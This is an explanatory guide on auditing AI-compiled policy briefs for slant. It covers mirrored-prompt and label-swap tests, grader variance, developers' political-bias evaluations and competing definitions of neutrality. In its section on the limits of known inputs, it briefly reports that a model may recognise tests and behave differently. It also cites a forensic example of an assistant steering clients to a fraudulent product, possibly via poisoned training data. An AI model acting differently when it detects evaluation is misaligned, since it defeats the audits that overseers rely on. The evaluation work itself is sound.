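The auditor also needs to know how often the process flags a fair brief as slanted. She can mix in briefs that experts have already checked thoroughly, without telling the critics or the judge which ones they are. If the critics mostly accuse these briefs of favouring grants too, the slant may come from the critics or the judge. In the planted-error test, most of the AI reviewers had a false-positive rate below 10% on unaltered papers.

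Some control briefs may be unsound. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), researchers reviewed 25 apparent false alarms by AI judges and found that none were actually false. In 22 cases the judge had caught a real error other than the one the researchers were looking for. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) reports a similar check on AI critics of scientific papers. Of 100 criticisms that matched nothing on the reference list, the researchers considered 67 valid and only 13 plainly wrong, although they were grading their own system. An expert should therefore read each charge against a control brief before the auditor counts it as false.

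A small set of controls gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. If the process wrongly flagged 10% of sound briefs as slanted, it would still clear 30 out of 30 about 4% of the time. When slanted briefs are uncommon, even a 10% error rate can mean that most flagged briefs are sound. Suppose 10 of a ministry's 100 briefs are slanted, and the process flags 8 of them along with 9 of the 90 sound ones. Nine of the 17 flagged briefs would then be sound, so the ministry should remeasure a sample or repeat the search before it rejects any of them.

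## The view that the system should be tested on known inputs

An auditor can test the compiling system on inputs she has written herself, much as she tests critics with control briefs. She then knows the right output before the system runs. The other methods compare a finished brief with something that may also be slanted, such as the work of human extractors, an alternative analysis or another model's output.

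Economists tested AI agents on known inputs by having them analyse simulated trials of an employment programme that had no effect, so any effect the agents reported was false. The method also works for testing how a system rates sources and words conclusions, and an auditor can reuse the inputs whenever the supplier updates the model. But a system that passes can still produce a slanted brief if an official's prompt or the available sources favour one side.

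### Three kinds of known input

Mirrored requests differ only in the side they favour. For example, an auditor asks the system for the best evidence that heat pump grants raise uptake and, in a separate session, for the best evidence that they don't. She doesn't know exactly what either answer should contain, but if equal treatment is the right standard for the question, she can expect the two to be equally thorough.

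In a label-swap test, the auditor changes only the named source of the evidence. For example, she asks the system to rate the reliability of a report evaluating a grant scheme. In half the runs, the title page attributes the report to the agency that ran the scheme, and in the other half to a householders' association. The rest of the text is identical, so a consistent difference in the ratings must come from the name. She has to decide beforehand whether the name should affect the rating, because an agency that evaluates its own scheme has a stake in the result.

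A planted-balance test uses a file of evidence with a known split. The auditor might write 20 short evaluations with the same methods and sample sizes, 10 that find a benefit from grants and 10 that find none. The system's summary should report an even split. The auditor should shuffle the evaluations between runs, because some summaries draw too heavily on whatever comes first.

A system that calls all evidence "mixed" would pass this test, so she also needs files with uneven splits, such as 14 to 6 and 6 to 14. For each file she can calculate

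balance = (favourable studies − unfavourable studies) / all studies

and then fit a line to the results:

reported balance = a + b × planted balance

An accurate system has a = 0 and b = 1. Suppose the system describes the 6 to 14 file as 8 to 12, the even file as 11 to 9, and the 14 to 6 file correctly. The planted balances are −0.4, 0 and 0.4, and the reported ones are −0.2, 0.1 and 0.4, so a is 0.1 and b is 0.75. The system leans towards grants and understates how lopsided the evidence is. The two errors cancel in the 14 to 6 file, so an auditor who used only that file would have found nothing wrong. If the summary gives no counts, the auditor can ask readers who don't know the planted split to estimate it from the wording.

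*Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* describes an experiment in which simulated patients suggested an incorrect diagnosis to six models, all now dated. If the models' errors had been random, a third of them would have matched the patient's suggestion. The actual share ranged from 46.7% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 81.0% for ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo. An auditor could run a similar test by having a simulated official mention a mistaken belief about grants, then counting how many of the system's errors agree with it.

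### What a split of 64 to 36 shows

Suppose the auditor runs 100 mirrored pairs on different subsidies. In 64 pairs the system gives the stronger answer to the request that favours the subsidy, and in 36 it does the reverse. If the system had no lean, each pair would be like a coin toss. The expected count would be 50, with a standard deviation of √(100 × ½ × ½), or 5, so

z = (64 − 50) / 5 = 2.8

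A split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur by chance about 0.7% of the time. The 95% interval for the share of pairs that favour the subsidy is about 54% to 73%.

This sign test is good evidence of a consistent difference, but it ignores the size of the difference in each pair. A single extra sentence of evidence could have decided each of the 64. The test also doesn't show where the difference came from. The research may really favour these subsidies, or the grader that compared the answers may be biased towards arguments for them. To check the grader, the auditor can give it pairs of arguments that people on both sides have judged equally good. She should also vary which answer comes first.

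The calculation assumes the pairs are independent. If she used 20 subsidies with five wordings each, and all five wordings always gave the same result, she would effectively have only 20 observations. Then z would fall to 2.8/√5, or about 1.25, which chance could easily produce.

The auditor should also report the number of ties along with the p-value, because the sign test leaves ties out. A 64 to 36 split gives the same p-value whether she ran 100 pairs with no ties or 1,350 pairs with 1,250 ties, but the net lean is 28% of all pairs in the first case and about 2% in the second.

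### How developers test their own models

Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, runs a mirrored test of this size, described in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). The test uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mostly in US politics. The nine task types range from evaluating the evidence for a position to telling a funny story that argues for it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each pair of responses, and the even-handedness score is the share of pairs it judged similarly helpful. The table also includes two newer models from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request.

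| Model | Results published | System prompt | Even-handed pairs | Uneven pairs (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | November 2025 | No | 97% | 41 |
| Grok 4 | November 2025 | Yes | 96% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | November 2025 | Yes | 95% | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | November 2025 | Yes | 94% | 81 |
| GPT-5 | November 2025 | No | 89% | 149 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | November 2025 | Yes | 66% | 459 |
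| Claude Mythos 5 | September 2026 | No | 94.9% | 69 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | No | 98.3% | 23 |

Two models from between these dates, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 95% and 96%, according to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026).

None of these scores shows the direction of a slant. Anthropic's technical notes, *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, explain that the grader can choose either response as better or call them similar, but the score counts only the "similar" verdicts. Llama 4's 459 uneven pairs could have split 230 to 229, which would be noise, or 300 to 159, which would be a strong lean. Even Mythos 5.1's score of 98.3% is compatible with a lean. If its 23 uneven pairs had split 17 to 6, the net lean would be less than 1% of all pairs, but a split that uneven would occur by chance only about 3.5% of the time. Anthropic has published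 the prompts and grading instructions, so an auditor could rerun the test and count the verdicts for each side.

She should also look at each type of task separately. Mythos 5.1 improved on its predecessor mainly in telling humorous political stories and trying to convince the user of a position, neither of which a ministry often needs. The prompts that ask for research or an evaluation of evidence are much closer to a brief.

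#### When graders disagree

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of the pairs they both graded for even-handedness. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed 85% of the time. But graders who both pass most pairs will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, the share of possible agreement beyond chance that graders achieve, was 0.55 for the two models. The 92% figure therefore overstates how well they agree on the uneven pairs, which matter most for detecting slant.

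The appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* explains some of the disagreement between Claude and GPT-5 as graders, which was largest for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful but only said that the issue was complex. It also passed some pairs in which both responses were useful but one was clearly better argued. Claude marked these pairs as uneven. Claude's stricter reading seems right for a policy brief, because a brief that gives a minister three studies for one side and a remark about complexity for the other is slanted.

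The same system card includes a test whose score does show the direction of errors. The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering asks, for example, which of two people at a book club was forgetful, when the text mentions only their ages. The right answer is "unknown". On versions that add enough detail to settle the question, Mythos 5.1 was right 89.9% of the time, with a bias score of −0.91%, and Claude Sonnet 5 was right 72.4% of the time, with a score of +1.77%. A negative score means that errors lean away from social stereotypes. Sonnet 5 made almost three times as many errors, but both models' errors were split about equally between the two directions. An auditor could score heat pump questions in the same way, with positive values for errors that favour grants.

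#### A test without the search stage

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that varies how loaded the question is. It uses about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from charged liberal to charged conservative. A GPT-5 model grades the answers from 0 to 1 on five kinds of bias. One kind, asymmetric coverage, means emphasising one legitimate perspective or leaving others out, which is close to slant in an evidence summary.

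GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier models. Its answers stayed close to objective when the question was neutral or mildly slanted, and strongly worded liberal questions affected them more than strongly worded conservative ones. OpenAI estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That figure is hard to interpret because most conversations are not about politics. If one response in 100 were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones.

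OpenAI left web search out of the evaluation because it involves separate systems for finding and selecting sources. For an auditor of briefs, this is the main gap, since a compiling system may introduce most of its slant at that stage. Anthropic's election tests measured how often the models searched the web when asked about the US midterms (92% of the time for Opus 4.7 and 95% for Sonnet 4.6), but not which sources they chose. To test selection, an auditor could connect the system to a closed collection of documents whose balance the auditor has set, then count how many it retrieves from each side. The supplier would need to cooperate if the system can normally search only its own databases.

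### Changing the name on the evidence

*Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models* (Germani and Spitale, *Science Advances*, 2025) reports an experiment in which four models rated how far they agreed with 4,800 statements on 24 social and political topics. The models were o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral, all now dated. Each rated every statement ten times, once with no source and once under each of nine source labels, such as "a person", "a person from China" or the name of another AI model, for a total of 192,000 ratings.

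Average agreement with the statements was generally above 90% when no source was given. It fell for all four models when the same statements were attributed to "a person from China". The drop was largest for DeepSeek, a Chinese model, at 6.2 percentage points. On international politics, agreement fell by 24.4 points for DeepSeek and 14.2 for Grok 2, but only 2.6 for o3-mini.

These drops reflect more than distrust of Chinese sources. In the preprint by Germani and Spitale, DeepSeek rated a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence at 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and at 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". DeepSeek's explanation was that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek agreed slightly more with statements under the Chinese label and slightly less under the American one. A label-swap test on a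 single topic could therefore mislead about how a system treats a source in general.

Three of the four models gave lower ratings on average when the label named the model itself as the author, so some of the drop may come from having any label at all. An auditor should compare the ratings given under one name with those given under another name and with no name.

#### Adding a placebo

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had a language model write two versions of a summary with the same content, then asked five small open models which was better. They showed the models either no labels, labels attributing one version to a language model and the other to an older extraction program, the same labels swapped, or a credible-looking but meaningless badge.

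With a plain prompt, the judges almost never called the two versions equal. Under the original labels, all the measured movement was towards the version that the labels favoured, and the placebo badge had a similar effect on three of the five judges. But when the researchers swapped the labels, almost none of the movement was towards the newly favoured version. If the judges had been following what the labels said, swapping them should have reversed the shift. The main measure is also only the share of movement in one direction, so a handful of changed verdicts could bring it to its maximum, and the paper has no confidence intervals. The experiment supports including a placebo more strongly than it supports the claim that models favour a particular kind of source.

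The researchers also showed judges the swapped labels and then revealed the original ones. With the plain prompt, judges changed 76 to 85% of their verdicts. When they had to quote evidence and fix their notes before scoring, they changed only 5 to 22%. Some of these changes may have been a reaction to the correction itself.

A press release carried by the news service idw advises users of language models to run a question with and without the source and to have the model score content against a rubric. Running the question twice is sensible, but the rubric may not help much. Tapwal and colleagues told some judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, and those judges still changed 76 to 82% of their verdicts after the reveal. They were also the most easily swayed when the researchers padded one version or made it sound more confident. A ministry could more simply remove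 publishers' names before the system rates the documents, and have a person consider conflicts of interest separately.

### Why the auditor must repeat the test

A result from one grader and one wording may not hold with a different grader or wording. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measured this in a safety test in which three AI judges rated 141 responses. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall result. Prompt wording alone accounted for less than 0.5%, but it affected some judges more than others, which accounted for another 12.4%.

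More test items don't solve the problem. Leaving out such interactions, for N items, V wordings and M judges,

variance of the result ≈ item variance/N + wording variance/V + judge variance/M

so adding items shrinks only the first term. In the earlier example, 64 of 100 pairs favoured the subsidy, with a standard error of 5 points. Suppose that graders differ in the share they report, with a standard deviation of 6 points. The standard error is then √(5² + 6²), or 7.8 points, and z falls from 2.8 to 1.8, which is no longer significant. If three graders gave an average of 64, the standard error would be √(5² + 6²/3), or 6.1 points, and z would be 2.3.

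In Messing's safety test, using three wordings and three judges took nine times as many judgments as using one of each, and cut the standard error by 49%. Using five wordings, three judges and eight repeats took 120 times as many judgments as the one-of-each design, but reduced the error by only another 5%. An auditor can therefore get most of the benefit from a fairly small design. But averaging won't remove a slant that all the judges share.

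The different wordings have to be versions of the same request. On a multiple-choice test, four wordings produced accuracy rates between 83.9% and 85.3%. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many answers were cut off. Messing excluded that wording, but counting the cut-off answers as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to wording from 2.7% to 70%.

Newer models are better graders, but the choice of model still affects the direction of their errors. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, which marked answers right or wrong with an average accuracy of 96.5%. Switching models could still change leniency, the share of a judge's errors in which it accepted a wrong answer, by up to 56.1 percentage points. When the models rated how toxic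 sentences were, using a scale from −3 to 3 inflated ratings by an average of 0.31 points, after conversion to a seven-point scale. An auditor who changes the grader or the scale between two audits could mistake the effect for a change in the system.

### Where known inputs fail

An auditor finds only the kinds of slant she thinks to test for. Pairs of Democratic and Republican prompts may not reveal a preference for new technology over old, or for national schemes over local ones, either of which could skew a brief on heat pumps. Testing for many kinds of slant produces false positives, so she should check any positive result with new inputs.

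Artificial files, such as twenty one-page evaluations with clear findings, are also easier to summarise than real collections of long reports with several estimates each, missing data and hedged conclusions. The auditor can make the test more realistic by editing real reports. For example, she could take a file in which 13 studies favour grants and 7 don't, and make a second version with every finding reversed. The two summaries should then lean equally far in opposite directions. But the model may remember the original studies from training, so she would need to change names and places too.

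A system may also behave differently when it recognises a test. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes an Anthropic analysis suggesting that the model of that name can often recognise tests.

Even an accurate test result may not apply to the version of the system that officials use. Anthropic reports scores for its models both with and without the system prompt used on its website, because the prompt can change how even-handed their answers are. A ministry's compiling system has its own prompt, tools and databases, so neither score describes it. The auditor needs to run her inputs through the ministry's own system, and again after each update. She should keep some of the inputs secret so that the supplier can't tune the system to pass.

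## The dispute over what counts as unslanted

An auditor who plants ten evaluations on each side of a question knows what a fair summary should look like, but real evidence seldom divides so neatly. People who agree on every fact in a brief can still disagree about whether it is slanted, because they compare it with different baselines.

Suppose a ministry wants to know whether wood-burning stoves make children's asthma worse. Of 20 sound published studies, 18 find that they do and two find no effect. Two AI systems each write a 20-paragraph brief on these studies, with no false statements. One gives ten paragraphs to each side (the equal brief), and the other gives 18 to the studies that found harm and two to the studies that found no effect (the proportional brief).

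### Five reference points

Truth is the most obvious standard for judging the briefs, and nobody can sensibly object to it. If stoves do harm children, a brief that leaves the minister thinking the question is open has misled her. But she needs the brief before anyone knows the answer, and for many questions nobody ever finds out. Until then, an auditor can only judge which brief is less likely to mislead. If stoves had no effect and each study had a 5% chance of finding harm by chance, about one of the 20 studies would find it. If stoves are harmful and each study had a 90% chance of detecting that, about 18 would. The two studies that found no effect are therefore roughly what we would expect if stoves are harmful and studies sometimes miss it, so the equal brief probably misleads. But if all 18 other studies share a flaw, such as ignoring that homes with stoves tend to be damp, the proportional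 brief is the misleading one.

An auditor who can't wait for the truth to be known can compare a brief with the body of eligible studies. Anyone can check this comparison today, including people who dislike the result. By this standard, the equal brief leans towards "no effect", since it spends half its space on a tenth of the studies. However, any gaps in the literature carry over into the comparison, and "in proportion" can mean several things. Suppose the 18 studies covered 100 children each and the other two covered 5,000 each. The two would then account for 10,000 of the 11,800 children, or 85%. If proportion were measured by children, the proportional brief would lean heavily towards harm.

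An auditor who judges a brief against the range of defensible analyses, as the m-value does, does not have to declare one analysis correct. If 95 of 100 reasonable ways of combining the studies show a harm, a brief that calls the evidence evenly divided is hard to defend. Someone still has to decide which analyses are reasonable. The range is also little help in judging how much space a brief should give each side, so a brief that gave both sides equal space would pass if it reported a typical combined estimate.

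Equal treatment of opposing sides is an attractive standard because the auditor needn't know who is right. If it means equal space, the proportional brief fails. The standard's main weakness is false balance, where less credible views appear as valid as better-supported ones. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) calls this "both-sidesism". Axios' report on the paired-prompt scores, *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias*, mentions studies in which models that focus on accuracy can look politically biased because the facts favour one side.

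Equal treatment can also mean applying the same rules to both sides. If the auditor reverses every finding, as in the test with edited reports, each side should get the treatment that the other had before. A system that gives each side space in proportion to the studies supporting it passes this test, and so does one that always gives each side half the space. Equal rules are a reasonable minimum for any brief, but they aren't enough to show which of these two systems is unslanted.

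Finally, an auditor can survey people on both sides about whether they approve of the brief. The survey doesn't require them to agree on the facts first, and a brief that only one side trusts won't help the two sides reach a decision. But people may approve of a misleading brief and reject an accurate one.

| Reference point | Equal brief | Proportional brief |
|---|---|---|
| Truth, if stoves prove harmful | Understates the harm | Passes |
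| Truth, if stoves prove harmless | Overstates the harm | Overstates it more |
| Eligible studies, each counted once | Leans towards no effect | Passes |
| Defensible analyses | Fails if it calls the evidence evenly divided | Passes |
| Equal space | Passes | Leans towards harm |
| Equal rules | Passes | Passes |
| Approval by both sides | Probably does better | Probably loses the sceptics |

Until the truth is known, the eligible studies are the best of these standards for a factual question like this one, provided the auditor weights them by quality and size. A minister who reads the brief that treats each side equally would be misled about what researchers have found.

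### Balanced approval

The last row of the table is a guess based on an experiment about political values. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, a paper from May 2026, turn approval into a definition of neutrality. Each possible answer to a question gets two scores, s₁ and s₂, for its average approval on each side. They set aside any answer if another does better with one side and no worse with the other. The answers that remain form the Pareto frontier, and

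neutral answer = the answer on the frontier with the smallest |s₁ − s₂|

They call this maximum equal approval. Without the frontier, an answer that both sides disliked equally would count as neutral.

The test of the definition used 200 questions from Reddit posts on 20 divisive US issues, such as abortion and gun control. Five AI models answered each question in their usual way. GPT 5.4 also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced answer, which had a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs. Then 7,434 Americans gave their own positions and submitted 208,152 ratings of the answers. Ratings ran from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means neither approval nor disapproval and 0.75 means "agree" with the statement "I approve of this AI response".

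| Answer | Approval on the conservative side | Approval on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, written for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, written for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude, usual answer | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The balanced answer came closest to the definition on 12 of the 20 issues, and no other type of answer did so on more than three. People approved of it only slightly less than an answer that took their side, although conservatives' approval fell by 26% on abortion. Liberals approved of the usual answers from GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama more than conservatives did.

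Grok's scores are nearly equal, but its usual answers reached the frontier on only one issue. Its average also hides differences between issues, since Grok leans liberal on abortion and conservative on deportation. An earlier study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall got a very different result. According to *AI's Political Architecture*, Americans rated Grok the most left-wing of the major models released by late summer 2025. The two studies used different versions of Grok and different questions, so both can be right. An auditor who reports that a model leans left should therefore name the version and the standard used.

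Applying balanced approval to the stove briefs is risky. Stray and colleagues deliberately chose questions of value, such as whether to support carbon taxes, over questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. They expect people to object to misleading arguments, which would push answers towards accuracy, but they leave that for future research. They also cite the "hostile media effect", in which people with strong views see even-handed coverage as biased against them. This effect might well lead stove owners to give an accurate brief low marks.

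The definition also needs a rule for which positions count as sides. One option is to include a position when enough people hold it. If a brief had room for four positions, any like-minded group containing a quarter of the population would get a place. This rule makes sense for deciding whether to ban stoves, but much less for deciding what smoke does to lungs, because a popular belief could be included without any study supporting it.

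### Whether neutrality can be defined at all

Fisher and colleagues argue that true political neutrality is impossible because a moderate view is still a political position and silence helps whichever side is already stronger. They propose eight ways to approximate neutrality, from refusing to answer to presenting every reasonable view, and describe the trade-offs of each.

Some of these approximations conflict. "Uniform neutrality" means that a system gives everyone much the same answer, while "reflective neutrality" means that each user gets a system that shares their politics. The chatbot that recommended strong AI regulation to a centre-left office and caution to a centre-right one would do well on the reflective standard and badly on the uniform one. The uniform standard is clearly better for evidence briefs, because the studies are the same for every reader.

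Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, object to the term "political bias" because, they argue, political neutrality is not well defined, so bias measured from it can't be either. Researchers can only measure where a model stands relative to others.

Researchers asked 43 models to vote on bills from Congress, decide Supreme Court cases and answer survey questions, which put the models on the same scales as legislators, justices and voters. Many models looked moderate overall because their strongly liberal positions on some topics offset strongly conservative ones on others, so an auditor who reported only the average would miss both leans.

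Their objection is persuasive for political positions but doesn't apply to a brief's factual claims. A brief that overstates unemployment in every region is biased in the ordinary statistical sense, whatever anyone thinks about neutrality.

Even relative positions can be hard to measure. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, September 2026) examined how stable AI models' scores are on the Political Compass, a 62-statement questionnaire that places people from −10 to +10 on an economic scale and a social scale. Eight open models took it in 14 languages, with 300 combinations of language, wording and answer format for each version of a model. Changing the language alone often moved a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points. Shifts of that size wouldn't hide a large lean, but they make a half-point gap between two models nearly meaningless.

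A score near the centre may not indicate moderate views either. A model that always picked the first option would score 4.36 points towards the authoritarian end with the answers in their standard order, but zero when the researchers averaged over reversed orders. The smallest model they tested scored close to zero, and its answers favoured a consistent direction no more often than chance. The larger models mostly leaned left and libertarian. None of the models had more than 32 billion parameters, so the best current models may give steadier scores. Still, a supplier's central score on such a test is poor evidence that its system writes unslanted briefs.

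### Measuring slant by vocabulary

Another way to find a text's relative position is to compare its phrases with those of two parties. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *What Drives Media Slant?*, did this for 433 US newspapers:

1. They counted phrases in the 2005 Congressional Record, the transcript of debates in Congress, and chose 1,000 that separated Republicans from Democrats well.
2. For each phrase p, they fitted a line relating how often a member used it to George W. Bush's share of the 2004 vote in that member's district or state. The line has an intercept aₚ and a slope bₚ, which is positive for phrases that members from Republican areas prefer.
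3. They measured each phrase's share of a newspaper's uses of all 1,000 phrases, fₚ, and calculated

slant = Σ bₚ(fₚ − aₚ) / Σ bₚ²

The result estimates how Republican an area the newspaper would represent if it were a member of Congress.

The tax on inherited estates is their clearest example. Republicans in Congress used "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, so they chose "death tax" 89% of the time. Democrats used "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times, so they chose "death tax" 15% of the time. The Washington Post used "estate tax" 13.7 times as often as "death tax", so its share for "death tax" was 7%. The more conservative Washington Times had a share of 43%.

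On this pair of phrases, even the Times was closer to the Democrats. "Estate tax" is also the tax's legal name, so a writer who merely uses the official term looks like a Democrat. The measure correctly puts the Times to the right of the Post, but it can't show which paper is unslanted. Gentzkow and Shapiro say explicitly that their index compares newspapers with one another, not with unbiased reporting.

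The index is also noisy. For members of Congress, its correlation with the voting measure was 0.61, so it explained about 37% of the variation. If it is equally noisy for newspapers, about 63% of the variation between them is noise. The researchers also had to exclude the Chicago Defender, which scored more than 13 standard deviations from the mean. Many of its matches were for "African American", a phrase that predicts liberal views in Congress, so the index counted coverage of a topic as evidence of ideology.

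Later researchers have expanded and updated the vocabulary. *Media Slant is Contagious* (2022) uses 14,224 two-word phrases. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, rebuilt the list from the 2021 Congressional Record. "Gun violence" is now among the Democratic phrases and "gas prices" among the Republican ones. A brief answering a minister's question about gas prices would therefore look Republican because of its subject. Wang and colleagues' scores for Reddit comments correlated only modestly with those of seven other classifiers.

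For evidence briefs, a bigger problem is that phrase counts don't measure what the evidence shows. The two stove briefs could use the same plain vocabulary and get almost the same score, and so could a brief with every estimate inflated. An auditor can use phrase counts to look for loaded wording, but not for slanted selection of evidence or slanted numbers.

### Judging two encyclopedias

AI models can read whole texts, so they might detect slant that counting phrases would not. In July 2026, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie tried this in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*. Grokipedia is an encyclopedia written by xAI's model Grok, and xAI promotes it as more neutral than Wikipedia. The researchers collected both encyclopedias' articles on 1,394 politicians who had served in government. Four models (Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Mistral Medium 3.5) rated each article from strongly biased against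 its subject (−2) to strongly biased in favour (+2).

The researchers adapted their definition of neutrality from Wikipedia's policy. Among other things, a neutral article presents all significant viewpoints "fairly and proportionally" and doesn't exaggerate fringe views. That definition would favour the proportional stove brief over the equal one.

The judges found bias in 39% of their ratings of Grokipedia and 29.7% of their ratings of Wikipedia. All four, including Grok, rated Grokipedia as more biased on average. The researchers also used experts' scores of the politicians' parties to examine whom each encyclopedia favoured. For each standard deviation further right a politician's party was on economic policy, Grokipedia's ratings were 0.22 points more favourable, while Wikipedia's hardly changed. For each standard deviation more a party supported LGBT equality, Wikipedia's ratings were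 0.08 points more favourable and Grokipedia's were about 0.10 points less favourable.

The percentages depend heavily on the judge. Claude found bias in 65% of the Wikipedia articles, and DeepSeek found it in 10%. All four judges gave the same rating only 24% of the time.

The comparison between the encyclopedias is more reliable. If W and G are the ratings the two articles on a politician deserve, and a judge adds the same amount c to both because it likes the politician, then

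(W + c) − (G + c) = W − G

and the judge's lean disappears. It doesn't disappear if the judge reacts to the text. A judge that noticed praise for free-market policies more readily than praise for social liberalism would make Grokipedia look worse.

Vlahos and colleagues take Grok's criticism of its own encyclopedia as a sign that the slant is in the articles. The criticism is evidence against Grok favouring its own work, but all four judges might lean the same way, and the researchers haven't compared the judges' ratings with people's. The researchers also worried that a definition based on Wikipedia's policy might favour Wikipedia. When they removed it and repeated the ratings for 100 pairs of articles, 86% of the ratings stayed the same. This is only partly reassuring, because the models may have learned Wikipedia's idea of neutrality in training. The judges also read each article without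 its sources, so they had little chance of noticing what it left out.

### Questions that can be settled and questions that can't

The two sides can settle some disputes by agreeing on what to compare. Suppose a brief puts economic growth at 0.4%. The statistics office had published 0.2% at the time and later revises it to 0.5%. The auditor can split the brief's error in two:

brief − revised figure = (brief − first figure) + (first figure − revised figure)

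In this example, the equation is −0.1 = 0.2 − 0.3. The brief's figure turned out 0.1 points too low because the system overstated the available figure by 0.2 points, and that figure was itself 0.3 points too low. To judge the system, the auditor should use the 0.2. Averaging this error over many figures would show whether the system tends to make the economy look better than the available data do. Comparing the brief with the revised figures shows how inaccurate the minister's information was.

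Disputes about selection can end similarly if officials with opposing views agree on the eligibility rules before the system runs and publish a list of qualifying studies. Suppose the stove brief cites four studies, two from each side. Four studies drawn at random from the list of 20 would include both no-effect studies only about 3.2% of the time. The officials may still disagree about stoves, and the list may contain human errors, but they can no longer disagree about whether the brief's selection resembles the list.

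Whether the ministry should restrict stoves depends on how much weight to give children's health against heating bills in rural homes. No list can settle that, and no study determines how many paragraphs each concern deserves. An auditor can still separate the brief's factual claims, which she can check, from its choices about values.

For the value choices, she can report the brief's position without calling it neutral or slanted. She might write that the brief gives health twice as much space as heating costs, that its emphasis is closer to a health charity's submission than to the stove makers', and that approval is 0.70 among supporters of a ban and 0.50 among opponents. If every reference point she uses shows the same direction of lean, her verdict doesn't depend on which one she chooses. If the results differ, she should say which choice the verdict depends on and leave that choice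 to the people making the decision.

She should also choose her reference points before she reads the brief, since afterwards she could probably find one to support whichever verdict she preferred. The ministry shouldn't choose them alone either. Axios reports that President Trump's order on "woke AI" requires government contractors' chatbots to be free of political bias, but that it defines bias in a way that points towards supporting the government's own position on contentious issues such as diversity programmes. A brief that only repeated the ministry's policy would pass a standard like that.

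## What an auditor can find with the brief, the sources and the system

Once an auditor has chosen a reference point, she can compare it only with what the ministry and its supplier let her see. Some people think the finished brief is enough, while others want the sources, the record of the system's work or the system itself.

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) sorts investigations of AI systems by what the investigator can access. A black-box investigator has only inputs and outputs, a grey-box investigator also has logs, prompts and stored documents, and a white-box investigator has the model's weights and training data. In the paper's example, a financial firm's AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can trace what the assistant retrieved and did, and the model's developer can check for poisoned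 training data. An outside regulator has to infer the cause from the assistant's behaviour, with much less confidence.

A reader of a published brief who can't query the system has even less access than that regulator. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats logs, source code and documentation as a separate kind of access, called "outside-the-box", and reports that outsiders currently get very little of it.

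### An invented brief on a wage subsidy

In this invented example, a ministry is deciding whether to extend a subsidy that pays part of the wages of people who have been unemployed for a long time. Its compiling system searches the literature and analyses a pilot that subsidised 1,000 people and had no room for another 1,000 eligible applicants. A year later, 400 of the subsidised people and 370 of the others were in lasting work. The difference is 3 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.2, so chance could explain it.

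The brief reports an effect of 12 points, more than five standard errors from zero. It contains five slants, all in favour of the subsidy:

1. The system leaves out contrary studies. Of 30 sound evaluations of similar schemes, 18 found a benefit and 12 didn't. The brief cites 17 of the 18 and 3 of the 12.
2. In cleaning, the system drops 80 subsidised people whose final payroll record is missing. Only 8 of them were in work, so the employment rate among the rest rises from 40% to 42.6%.
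3. It counts every borderline case, such as a person on a zero-hours contract, as lasting work. The ministry's definition would have counted half of them. Subsidised jobs are more often borderline, so this adds 30 people to the subsidised group and 10 to the other, and the gap grows to 7.9 points.
4. It compares the subsidised people with 1,000 unemployed people in neighbouring districts, of whom only 34% found work. The gap is now 11.9 points. A defender could argue that employers in the pilot hired some of the rejected applicants anyway, which would make them a poor comparison.
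5. The results section gives the effect for people with complete records in two pilot districts. The front page states that wage subsidies get the long-term unemployed into lasting work.

### With the brief alone

An auditor who has only the brief would miss most of this. The employment rate passes forensic tests, since 422 out of 920 is 45.9%, and 20 studies are too few for a good test of selection. A split of 17 to 3 looks suspicious, but a scheme that worked well could also produce it. If the brief mentions 1,000 participants in one place and 920 in another, she can ask about the other 80. She can detect the slanted wording by comparing the front page with the results section, as long as the results section includes the qualifiers.

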